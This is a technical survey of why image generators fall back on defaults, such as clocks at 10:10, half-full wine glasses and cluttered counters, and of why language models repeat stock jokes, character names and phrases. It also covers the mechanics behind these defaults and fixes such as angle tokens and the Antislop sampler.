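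Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, from July 2025, reports that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash still couldn't draw a completely full glass, while GPT-4o's glasses were almost full and sometimes full to the brim. Changing "completely full" to "filled to the brim" made no difference, much as rewording the time didn't help with clocks. Rapidata sells human feedback for training models, and its post is mainly about using that feedback to fix Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. In one training attempt, the glasses were full but the liquid looked more like beer, apparently because the model had learned to associate full glasses with beer.

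OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, still uses the full wine glass request as a test in a set of image benchmarks that covers 39 models, according to Thomas in *Image Benchmarks*. The prompt in OpenRouter's *Full wine glass* is for white wine level with the rim, seen straight on at eye level so that any gap is easy to see. OpenRouter shows the pictures side by side and lets viewers judge them. Image generators have been able to produce a full wine glass since spring 2025, but there is no success rate for the 2026 models to compare with Cazzaniga's figures for clocks.

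A model that gets past one default may still fall back on others. In the same spring, Lindström (2025) asked the new GPT-4o generator for a clock showing 18:30 and judged only one of its four pictures correct (*Systematic Analysis on GPT-4o, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5*). DALL·E 3 drew hands pointing at the 10 and the 2.

### Empty shelves and absent objects

Image generators have similar trouble with emptiness. In *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025) give the example of "a kitchen counter without any food", which produced a counter covered in food. Their test has 200 prompts about ordinary objects that are empty or lack something, half machine-generated and half written by people. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether each picture matched its prompt. They also ran 214 suitable prompts from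 an existing benchmark, which are often more complicated, such as one for a picture of two girls, only one of whom wears glasses.

| Model | Chen and colleagues' 200 prompts | 214 prompts from the existing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 31% | 16% |
| SDXL | 33% | 15% |
| Flux Dev | 19% | 11% |
| OmniGen | 20% | 13% |

Flux Dev is newer and generally more capable than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it did only half as well on the 200 prompts.

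Chen and colleagues offer two reasons. Most web pictures of a kitchen shelf show it full, and captions tend to list only what is in a picture. The first is a strong default of the same kind as 10:10. The second is a problem with words like "without", and it can cause a failure even when there is no strong default. A bottle isn't a standard part of a table, so if a model adds one to "a table without a bottle", the word "bottle" in the prompt may well be responsible. The test contains both types of prompt, so not all of its failures count as overrides.

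The researchers' attempt at a fix suggests that the models could already draw empty objects. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw empty objects, used GPT-4o-mini to discard the pictures that got it wrong, and trained all five models on the remaining 7,600. On the 200 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from 38 to 54 percent after training on its own filtered pictures, and Flux Dev improved from 19 to 56 percent. GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. A different automatic measure also improved, by an average of 17 points instead of 25.

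### Four-eared rabbits and bicycles without wheels

Over several years, the computer scientist Ernest Davis has given OpenAI's image generators the same set of odd requests, most of them for an object or animal with unusual parts. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024) reports the results from November 2024, when he gave ChatGPT three tries at each of 17 prompts and explained the mistake after each wrong picture. ChatGPT failed on 11. When Davis asked for a rabbit with four ears, ChatGPT drew two ears and still wrote that the rabbit had four. When he asked for a violin without a bridge, it drew one with a bridge three times in a row.

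By July 2025, ChatGPT had the GPT-4o image generator. Davis (2025) repeated the prompts in a report of the same title and found that only four of the 11 still failed. ChatGPT drew the requested four-eared rabbit and the violin without a bridge on the first try.

The four remaining failures have different causes. The airplane with eagle's wings is the clearest override, because the plane again had both the eagle's wings and its ordinary ones. The bicycle without wheels at first had a front wheel, and after a correction Davis's remaining complaint was about the chain. The cup with many holes was shown holding coffee. When asked for a bicycle with orange pedals, ChatGPT never showed both pedals, and it also failed when Davis simply asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible. Errors with chains and pedals can occur without a competing default, since the model makes them on ordinary bicycles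 too. Seventeen prompts are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the repeats show that some stubborn defaults gave way within eight months.

Lindström's thesis at the University of Tartu is useful mainly as a baseline, since most of its 25 prompts are for things with a fixed standard appearance, such as a die, a chessboard or a piano keyboard. Three models each drew four pictures per prompt. GPT-4o's pictures were completely correct 31 percent of the time, DALL·E 3's 12 percent and Stable Diffusion 3.5's 11 percent. The grading was strict, and a guitar with a few blurry strings counted as wrong, but the models also often failed to produce the standard version of an object. DALL·E 3, for example, drew a die with five dots on every visible side. These failures are not overrides, since the models got the picture wrong even when the prompt called for the conventional version.

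A few of Lindström's cases look like overrides. GPT-4o drew regular octagons without trouble, but when asked for an irregular one, it drew a regular octagon both times. It also drew pentagons when asked for heptagons. Seven-sided shapes are presumably much rarer in pictures than five-sided ones, though nobody has checked this for GPT-4o's training data.

### Scenes that contradict ordinary experience

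The largest test of this kind, in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), compares ordinary and impossible versions of the same scene. It uses 1,092 sets of three prompts about subjects such as physics, biology and geography. In each set, one prompt follows the laws of nature, another changes a law and describes what the result looks like, and a third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. Two AI judges scored 14 models' pictures from 0 to 1.

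All 14 models did worse when the described scene contradicted experience. The scores from one of the judges, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, give an idea of the range:

| Model | Ordinary scene | Changed law, result described | Changed law, result not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
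| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The scores for ordinary scenes and for changed laws with a described result are the relevant ones for overrides, since the last column also depends on the model's ability to reason. Part of the gap between these two scores comes from the scoring rule, which gives a changed scene zero if the model scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version. This rule lowers weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores.

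In Lei and colleagues' test of 14 models, being good at drawing ordinary scenes doesn't seem to make a model worse at drawing impossible ones. The four closed commercial models score highest on both. Lei and colleagues nevertheless argue that better knowledge of the normal world can make a model worse at departing from it, an effect they call "prior lock-in". They point to Qwen-Image, which draws ordinary scenes well and impossible ones poorly.

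Smaller experiments on the ten open models help separate the causes. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 when a prompt asked for two things that commonly go together, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when the pair was rare. When the test used simple symbols and rules, most models did badly whether the rule was normal or unusual, such as gravity pulling to the left. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 in both cases, so its failures there can't be due to a default. Replacing the names of objects and attributes with descriptions raised the scores for impossible scenes by 0.01 to 0.09, which suggests that familiar names trigger familiar pictures, but only slightly.

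Nano Banana Pro had the best results in this test, but in Cazzaniga's study on Magnific it produced no fully correct picture when the prompt gave the times in digits. Success with one group of strange requests is evidently a poor predictor of success with another.

### When the model can't interpret the prompt

In all these cases the picture at least shows the right subject, such as a watch with the wrong time. Simonen and colleagues studied a stranger failure in Midjourney, in which even the subject is unrelated to the prompt. For example, someone who enters "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from discarded leftovers, may get a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face. Someone else may get nearly the same woman from a different unfamiliar word.

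The researchers first wrote prompts that they expected to confuse the model, and sorted the results by eye into ten recurring types of picture. To look for the same effect in ordinary users' prompts, they grouped the resulting images by visual similarity and kept the groups whose prompts had little in common. This method finds similar images reliably, but it doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize the words. Midjourney doesn't disclose its training data, so outsiders can't check which terms were missing from it.

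These default images have a different cause from overrides. A word with no learned meaning fits every picture about equally well, so the output follows the prior. In an override, the prompt favors the requested picture, but not by enough to outweigh a strong default.

The remedies differ as well. A user who wants a picture of pagpag, an unfamiliar word, can describe the food instead. More detailed wording didn't help with clocks, and many models needed a drawing. Familiar words can even mask an unfamiliar one. Simonen and colleagues compare familiar words to magnets, and report that adding "donald" to a Midjourney prompt may bring in Donald Trump. Most users rarely see a default image because they write long prompts with many familiar words. Those who do see one may not notice, because the pictures are attractive and people are good at finding a connection to the prompt that isn't there.

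## Why a written prompt often fails to move the image

An image model processes the prompt "a watch showing 2:35" through a text encoder, the cross-attention layers of a neural network and, usually, dozens of denoising steps. The requested time can get lost at any of these stages, and the user sees a watch at 10:10 in every case.

### From the written time to the hands

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into an embedding. Developers usually take this encoder from an earlier project. According to *TextTIGER* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use both CLIP and T5, a language model from Google, while Qwen-Image uses a Qwen language model. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, compared with 512 for T5 and 4,096 for Qwen-Image's encoder, so CLIP may drop the end of a long prompt.

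*TIE* (2026) explains that CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so each embedding reflects only its own token and the tokens before it. In "a watch showing 2:35", the embedding for "watch" contains nothing about the time. The later embeddings do contain information about the time, but this only helps if the embeddings for 2:35 and 6:50 differ in a way the image network has learned to use.

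The image network takes in the prompt through cross-attention. At every denoising step, it computes a weight for each token in each region of the picture and mixes the token embeddings in those proportions. To draw a clock showing 2:35, it needs high weights for the time tokens where the hands are, and it must have learned which angles go with those tokens. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of misplaced weights. Given a prompt for a gorilla and a mechanical monkey, one model put the weights for "monkey" on the gorilla, drew the gorilla with robotic features and left out the monkey.

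Denoising settles the coarse structure of a picture first. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) points out that even the first estimate of the finished image, made from pure noise, already contains the layout, main colors and positions of objects. If the early steps also settle the pose of the hands, the prompt has little time to change it.

Some image models draw watches with the requested time in the date window. This suggests that, at least in those models, the text encoder preserves the requested time and the failure comes later.

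### Uninformative captions matter as much as skewed photographs

Bayes' rule, p(image | text) ∝ p(image) × p(text | image), shows how a model could fail even if it reproduced its training data perfectly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 percent of watch photos show 10:10 and 0.1 percent show 2:35. Suppose also that "2:35" appears by mistake in 0.001 percent of the captions for 10:10 photos, and that most captions for 2:35 photos don't mention the time.

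| Pose | Share of watch photos | Captions that say "2:35" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | 70% | 0.001% | 7 in a million |
| 2:35, if 1% of captions state the time | 0.1% | 1% | 10 in a million |
| 2:35, if 0.1% of captions state the time | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

With the better captions, 2:35 gets 10/17 (about 59 percent) of the probability shared by the two poses, compared with 1/8 (12.5 percent) with the worse captions. Both cases use the same photographs, with 700 watches at 10:10 for every one at 2:35. A developer with the worse captions could reach 59 percent by stating the time in ten times as many captions or by finding ten times as many photos of watches at 2:35.

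The example treats each clock time as a separate fact to memorize. A model that had learned the general rule relating a watch's hands to digits could draw 2:35 without having seen a watch at that time. But it would still need captions that mention times to learn that rule.

### Guidance strengthens the prompt and reduces variety

Classifier-free guidance makes a diffusion model follow a prompt more closely by exaggerating the difference the prompt makes at each denoising step. Researchers often write the guidance strength, s in the earlier formula, as w. At w = 1 there is no exaggeration.

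In Bayesian terms, guidance roughly replaces p(text | image) with p(text | image)^w, which gives more weight to the fit between text and image but leaves the prior unchanged. With the worse captions in the example, the text "2:35" fits a 2:35 photo 100 times better than a 10:10 photo. At w = 2 this ratio becomes 10,000 to 1, which outweighs the 700 to 1 prior for 10:10, and the share of 2:35 images rises from 12 to 93 percent. But if the model has learned no link between written times and the position of the hands, the prompt fits both poses equally well, and guidance can't favor either one because a ratio of 1 stays 1 at any power.

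The same exponent reduces variety. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that photos of a watch on a cluttered desk, on someone's wrist and in close-up on a white background are equally common, but the caption "a watch" fits the wrist photos twice as well as the desk photos, and the close-ups four times as well. At w = 1, the output is 57 percent close-ups, 29 percent wrist photos and 14 percent desk photos. At w = 3, it is 88 percent close-ups, 11 percent wrist photos and 1 percent desk photos. If the close-ups come mostly from shops, guidance also increases the share of watches at 10:10 whenever the prompt doesn't specify a time. This could be one reason why generators draw 10:10 so often, but the experiments on guidance used other subjects, such as zebras and dogs.

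The exponent is only an approximation. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the distribution that a guided sampler without added randomness actually produces. This distribution contains an extra factor that makes an image less likely if its denoising path passes through regions where the estimates with and without the prompt disagree strongly.

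In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) explain when variety disappears. They model the acceptable images for a prompt as several clusters, some larger than others. In the early steps, guidance pulls every picture toward a point beyond the weighted average of the clusters, which favors the larger ones. In the middle steps, each picture moves into a nearby cluster. A picture that starts close enough to a small cluster will still reach it at any guidance strength, but few are close enough after the early steps. In the late steps, guidance squeezes the pictures within each cluster together. Tests on real image generators supported this account, with strong early guidance reducing overall variety and strong late guidance making the fine details nearly identical.

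How much variety a user loses depends on the prompt. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, generated pictures with a small version of FLUX.2 at several guidance strengths. At w = 1, the pictures for each prompt differed widely in layout, light, pose and style. At w = 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, all the corgis in space had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still showed different buildings at w = 13. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), as the strength rose from 3.5 to 7.5, Stable Diffusion 1.4's Vendi score fell, and so did its recall, the share of the real images' variety that the generated images cover.

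Metzer and colleagues also prove that as w rises, the same small gain in alignment with the prompt requires a larger increase in KL divergence from the output at w = 1. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and they measure alignment by the average log-probability that the model's own estimates assign to the prompt given the image. For an ideal sampler, the increase in divergence is w − 1 times the gain in alignment, so it equals the gain at w = 2 and is six times the gain at w = 7. In their experiments, ordinary guidance increased the divergence by even more than this minimum.

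Several variants of guidance try to lose less variety:

| Variant | Change to ordinary guidance |
|---|---|
| Interval guidance | applies guidance only at intermediate noise levels |
| Time-varying schedules | change the strength from step to step |
| Autoguidance | replaces the estimate without the prompt with one from a weaker version of the model |
| CFG++ | guides the estimate of the clean image but adds noise back with the estimate that ignores the prompt |
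| Adaptive projected guidance | shrinks the part of the correction that points the same way as the estimate with the prompt |
| Frequency-split guidance | guides fine detail more strongly than coarse structure |

Jin and colleagues, as well as Jiang and Ma, report a better balance of quality and variety with their own schedules. Metzer and colleagues found that adaptive projected guidance beat ordinary guidance on two FLUX.2 models but made little difference on simpler models. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) found that strong guidance of the coarse structure causes most of the loss, and the frequency-split method is based on that finding. These methods help with prompts that a model can already follow, but if a model hasn't learned to connect "2:35" with the angles of a clock's two hands, none of them supplies that connection.

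### Giving the model angles instead of words

*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, by Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), tries to supply that link directly. The researchers first tested four pretrained models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. They asked each model to draw clocks showing all 48 quarter-hour times in 20 styles, for a total of 960 clocks per model. Three automatic readers (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialized clock reader) then checked the images. According to each reader, fewer than 1 percent of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested position.

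The hands were off by about 90 degrees on average, which is also the error expected if the requested time had no effect, whether the hands pointed in random directions or always stood at 10:10. If the approximate formula above were exact, then at the guidance strength of 7.5 used for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a prompt that fit the requested pose just 2.4 times as well as it fit 10:10 would have overcome a prior of 700 to 1. The failures therefore suggest that the written time had almost no influence on the hands, so even a much weaker prior would have outweighed it.

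The researchers then replaced the written time with two angles. For a time of h hours and m minutes, measured clockwise from 12 o'clock in degrees, these are

hour hand = 30 × (h + m/60)  minute hand = 6 × m

At 2:35, the hour and minute hands are at 77.5 and 210 degrees. Each angle θ becomes the pair (sin θ, cos θ), which changes smoothly all the way around the dial. A plain number of degrees would be a poor code because 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers but almost the same direction. A small network turns the four sine and cosine values into two special tokens, one for each hand. The tokens fill the gaps in a sentence such as "a … hour hand and a … minute hand, a black analog clock", which then enters the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

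The researchers trained only the small network and LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the image network. They left the encoder and the original image network unchanged. They trained on 10,406 synthetic clocks covering 712 of the 720 possible times, with times near 10:10 rarer than average. For 55 percent of the training examples, the software confined each token's cross-attention to a box around the matching hand. For another 30 percent, it used a box around the whole clock. It used no box for the rest, so that the finished model could work without boxes.

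At first the model sometimes drew the right two angles but gave them to the wrong hands. A second round of training addressed this with a hand-swap objective. The network receives the same noisy picture with the two tokens in the correct order and with the tokens exchanged, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(β [r(correct) − r(exchanged)])

where r is how much training has reduced the denoising error compared with a fixed reference version, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when training helps more with the correct order than with the exchanged one. This is close to DPO, with the exchanged tokens in the role of the rejected answer. It raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the reader.

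The finished model placed both hands within 6 degrees of their correct positions on 63 to 78 percent of the clocks. Three human annotators read 100 of its clocks and put the figure at 75 percent. The result varied between training runs, mainly because the models from some runs swapped the hands more often. Across three runs, the specialized reader's figure averaged 72 percent, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

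The same approach worked for fractions of round objects, such as 40 percent of a cookie. The size of a slice is also an angle, so the researchers trained a second version of the model with tokens for the slice's two edges. The pretrained models came within 0.10 of the requested fraction about 20 percent of the time, roughly as often as random guessing would, and the correlation between requested and drawn fractions was almost zero. The new model came that close 89.5 percent of the time, and 88.8 percent of the time for kinds of objects that were not in its training data. However, it can draw a thin slice when asked for a whole pizza, because it encodes angles by their sine and cosine, which are the same for 0 and 360 degrees.

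### Was it the new code or the new pictures?

The model that drew the correct times received the time in a new way and was also trained on new pictures. Güzelant and colleagues ran several comparisons on Stable Diffusion 2.1 that help separate the effects of these two changes. The ranges cover the three automatic readers.

| Training and input | Both hands within 6 degrees |
|---|---|
| No new training, time in digits | 0.4–0.9% |
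| No new training, hand positions in words | 0.3–0.8% |
| New pictures, time in ordinary text | 0.2–0.7% |
| New pictures, angles as plain numbers | 0.0–0.9% |
| New pictures, angles sorted into fixed steps | 20–55% |
| New pictures, sine and cosine, no boxes in training | 9–10% |
| New pictures, sine and cosine, boxes in training | 63–78% |

The new pictures didn't help while the time was still written as ordinary text, even though 10:10 was no longer overrepresented in them. The comparison between plain numbers and sine-cosine pairs is stronger evidence that the encoding matters, because only the code for the angle differs, and accuracy rises from almost nothing to more than 60 percent. The researchers conclude that the geometric tokens, not the additional data, account for the improvement. That is largely right, but without the boxes, the same tokens reached only about 10 percent. The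 network evidently needed both a usable code for the angle and help connecting that code to the hands.

These comparisons show only what a small adapter can learn from 10,000 pictures. Ordinary text can specify a time, since the two GPT 2.5 models in Cazzaniga's study drew all the requested times from text alone. A model can therefore somehow learn to connect the words to the picture, perhaps with far more examples.

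### Evidence for and against the rival explanations

The skew toward 10:10 in photographs is the best explanation for why so many wrong clocks show that time. In a separate count by Güzelant and colleagues, 10:10 was the most common time on clocks made by Flux.2, appearing on 48 percent of the readable ones, although the prompts had asked for a range of times. But the skew can't be the whole cause, because many of the wrong clocks in both studies showed some other time, and correcting the skew in the new training pictures brought no improvement by itself.

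Poor captions would explain why the link between written times and clock hands is so weak. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of failures with complicated prompts, makes a similar case about words like "without", which rarely appear in web image captions. The evidence for clocks is indirect. A proper test would be to train the same model twice on the same millions of pictures, with captions that state the time in only one of the two runs. No one seems to have published such a test.

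To test text encoders, Wang and colleagues trained 27 image models on the same 46 million captioned pictures, changing only the encoder or the way the image network used its output. They then used GPT-4o to score how well the models' pictures matched 1,600 difficult prompts.

| Text encoder | All prompts | Counting | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| T5 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
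| Mistral-7B, last layer only | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, average of all layers | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| bge-Gemma2, average of all layers | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The encoder matters, but the two Mistral rows use the same encoder, and the score rises by 0.09 because the image network gets the average of all the encoder's layers instead of the last one. The encoder already had the information, but the image network wasn't receiving it in a good form. The CLIP model was also less than a tenth the size of T5 and had a shorter prompt limit, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Wang and colleagues add that guidance strength may affect the score more than the choice of encoder.

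*DiT-Air* (2025) ranked text encoders differently. In its tests, a version of CLIP that reads in both directions did best on most measures, and T5 did worst. A language model came first on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear with the right colors, counts and positions. The best encoder apparently depends on the rest of the system, and CLIP is not too weak in every case.

The clock experiment is further evidence against blaming the encoder alone. Güzelant and colleagues fed their tokens through the unchanged CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which passed on the angles well enough for the model to draw accurate clocks. When they inserted the tokens after the encoder, accuracy dropped to between 0 and 0.5 percent. This fits *ORCA* (2026), which observes that models with both CLIP and T5 still put colors on the wrong objects. The paper argues that this happens because the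 encoder preserves the sentence's structure in a form shaped by language, and training doesn't directly reward the image network for translating that structure into a visual form.

Attribute binding means attaching each property to the right object. Given the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball", a model that fails at this might draw a blue cube. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) suggests that the source of such errors varies from model to model. It tested adding position instructions to the prompt and, separately, adjusting the cross-attention. The added text improved colors in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, only about a third as much as in Sana, an image generator that uses the language model Gemma. Adjusting the attention helped Stable Diffusion more. A likely reason is that CLIP's embeddings poorly represent which adjective belongs to which noun, so better wording has less effect.

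Clocks are an unusually clean test of binding, because a model can mix up the two hands of a clock and, in Cazzaniga's pictures of three clocks, can also mix up the clocks' times. When the prompt gave the times in digits, only 4 of the 540 dials showed a time that belonged to one of the other clocks. Together with the dials whose hands were swapped, these make up about a tenth of the failures, far fewer than the dials at 10:10. The need for a hand-swap objective also shows that binding errors occur, but they are a minor part of this problem.

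Vatsa and colleagues go further and blame the architecture. They argue that attention uses continuous weights and has no built-in way to count or apply strict logic, so larger models of the same kind won't close the gap. They also report that prompts combining several requirements fail more often than the failure rates for the individual requirements would predict. The GPT 2.5 models set six hands correctly in every picture, which makes the pessimism about current systems look overstated, at least for clocks. OpenAI's design may differ from those in the survey.

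### Do language models and reasoning explain the recent gains?

Some newer image generators use a large language model as their text encoder, and some write out a plan before they draw. Either could help with unusual requests. In the clearest comparison, Lei and colleagues tested the open model BAGEL with and without a written reasoning step. Reasoning raised its score for impossible scenes from 0.29 to 0.42 when the prompt described the result, and from 0.15 to 0.26 when the model had to work the result out. Its score for rare pairs of objects or attributes rose from 0.83 to 0.90. But reasoning improved the model in general and did not just weaken its defaults, since the score for ordinary scenes also rose, from 0.73 to 0.82.

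FLUX.2-dev still did better than BAGEL with reasoning on impossible scenes when the prompt described the result. Lei and colleagues suspect that FLUX.2-dev's large text encoder gives it an advantage over open models that handle text and images in a single network. The clock results are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since the related commercial models Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max ignored every written time.

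Lei and colleagues also propose that defaults in diffusion models depend on particular words, while those in single-network models lie deeper. Their evidence is that replacing the names of things with descriptions helped the diffusion model FLUX.2-dev most, by 0.09, and the single-network model Janus-Pro hardly at all. The other models don't fit this pattern. The diffusion models Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5 gained only 0.02, while the single-network model Show-o2 gained 0.06.

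A reasoning step could turn "2:35" into "the minute hand points at the 7" before the model starts drawing. Cazzaniga's descriptions of the hands already supplied this rewording, and on average they worked no better than digits. For most models, then, reasoning would have to do more than reword the request, for example by sketching the dial or by checking and correcting the finished picture.

It is unclear whether the GPT 2.5 models do anything like this, because Cazzaniga couldn't see how the platforms processed the prompts. The models' success could come from reasoning, a better encoder, captions that mention the time, or deliberate training on clocks. Comparing models within a product line doesn't settle the question either. Seedream 5 Pro got all nine pictures right from digits and Seedream 5 Lite got none, but the two may differ in several of these ways.

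## Stock phrases, recurring names and familiar answers in language models

A single piece of text rarely reveals a default, because any story may have a hero called Elias and any scientist may write "delve", whereas one picture is enough to show that a watch has the wrong time. To find defaults in text, researchers have to count words, names or jokes across many outputs and usually compare the counts with human writing.

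### Twenty-five jokes

In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT about a thousand times for a joke, using ten wordings and a new conversation for each request (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023). They received 1,008 jokes, since one of the wordings sometimes produced several at once. After they grouped different versions of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008, or 91 percent.

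| Joke | Times |
|---|---|
| the scarecrow that won an award for being outstanding in its field | 140 |
| the tomato that turned red on seeing the salad dressing | 122 |
| the math book that was sad about its many problems | 121 |
| the scientists who don't trust atoms, which make up everything | 119 |
| the cookie that saw a doctor because it felt crumbly | 79 |

Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that ChatGPT might be using a fixed list of jokes, but random picks from a list would have repeated the jokes more evenly. All 25 jokes were easy to find on the web in the same wording. About half of ChatGPT's other jokes were variations on them.

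Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the commercial models of 2026, but smaller samples suggest that the problem persists. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten replies to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model after ordinary fine-tuning. They contain only five different jokes, with one about a chicken at a séance appearing four times and the one about atoms three times. Two replies picked at random would match 20 percent of the time, while the published counts for ChatGPT in 2023 imply roughly 7 to 9 percent. Ten replies are too few for a firm comparison, but they show no sign of improvement.

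Different companies' models also tell the same jokes. The web post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* reports one reply each from OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three told the atoms joke. Axios' *AI asks* (2025) found that five chatbots repeated each other's jokes when it asked for the funniest one they knew. In *Persona Generators* (2026), the jokes from standard prompts clustered around a few subjects, including atoms, skeletons and a snail at a car dealership.

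### Elias and the lighthouse

Models also repeat themselves in stories, which give them far more freedom than jokes do. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3. They gave each model five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the resulting stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one word from a set of just 11. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 percent, "keeper" in 48 percent and the name Elias in 27 percent. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

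These were small, cheap models, but Hamilton and Mimno observed that large and small models from the same family write similar stories. Other companies' models also show the pattern. In a test described by 404 Media, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini often began their stories with lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

The favorite names have changed over time. In Hamilton's earlier study of three OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo kept returning to Amara, Rachel and Mary.

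### Measuring "slop"

Many people call such repetitive or low-quality machine text "slop". According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), Shaib and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of slop with three themes and seven categories, and found that language models can't detect slop reliably.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, use a narrower, statistical definition. For a word or phrase p, they compute

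ρ(p) = frequency of p in the model's text / frequency of p in human text

They had each model write 2,000 pieces from Reddit writing prompts. For single words, they took human frequencies from wordfreq, a database of general word frequencies. For runs of two or three words, they used Reddit stories and books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They removed very common words such as "the" before counting these runs, so the three-word entries in the table are not complete phrases. The results are for Google's open model Gemma 3 12B.

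| Word or three-word run | Times as frequent as in human text |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

The ratio for Elara is so high partly because the name is almost absent from human text. The ratios for the other single words are harder to interpret. Characters in fiction stammer more often than people in general writing, so human novelists would also have a high ratio when compared with general word frequencies. The comparison is fairer for the three-word runs because their baseline is mostly stories.

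Readers can notice a phrase even when models overuse it by a fairly low ratio. Paech and colleagues found that some models write sentences of the type "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as people do. That ratio is far below 85,513, but people already use this construction fairly often, so readers see it very often when a model uses it six times as much.

### How the Antislop sampler removes a phrase

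The simplest way to stop a model from using a word is to ban its first token. But if the software splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Asking the model to avoid a list of words doesn't work well either, and can make those words more likely.

Paech and colleagues' sampler waits until a complete listed phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

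p(new) = p(old) × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (practically a complete ban). Before drawing, the sampler discards every token that is much less likely than the top candidate, so that it doesn't replace a cliché with nonsense. If the same token comes up again anyway, the sampler lets the phrase stand, which avoids an endless loop.

In the paper's example, "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and the sampler discards tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top one. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "mural", has 0.0005. The penalty cuts "tapestry" to 0.0099, but "mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, so the sampler discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry". Suppose instead that in a story about a city, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.30 and "maze" has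 0.20 (invented numbers). The same penalty cuts "tapestry" to 0.003, less than a tenth of 0.20, so the sampler discards it. The method removes a phrase that is only a default but allows it where the request calls for it.

With a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed 90 percent of listed phrases in ordinary writing but still allowed them when the prompt asked for them. A complete ban removed all of them, and an AI judge rated the writing slightly better than before. The sampler can also detect sentence patterns, and it eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen model. However, it slows generation because every return to an earlier token wastes work. A list of 1,000 phrases cut generation speed by 69 percent, and 8,000 phrases cut it by 96 percent.

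To avoid this cost, Paech and colleagues also developed a training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a listed phrase would begin. For a story that has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected next token is "Elara" and the preferred ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". The method works on logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For a preferred token c and the rejected token r with logits y(c) and y(r), the main part of the loss is

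softplus(m − [y(c) − y(r)])

where softplus is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. Training pushes the preferred token's logit up relative to the rejected one, and this push switches off once the lead reaches the margin m. Two further penalties keep logits close to their original values, with little freedom for tokens that are neither preferred nor rejected.

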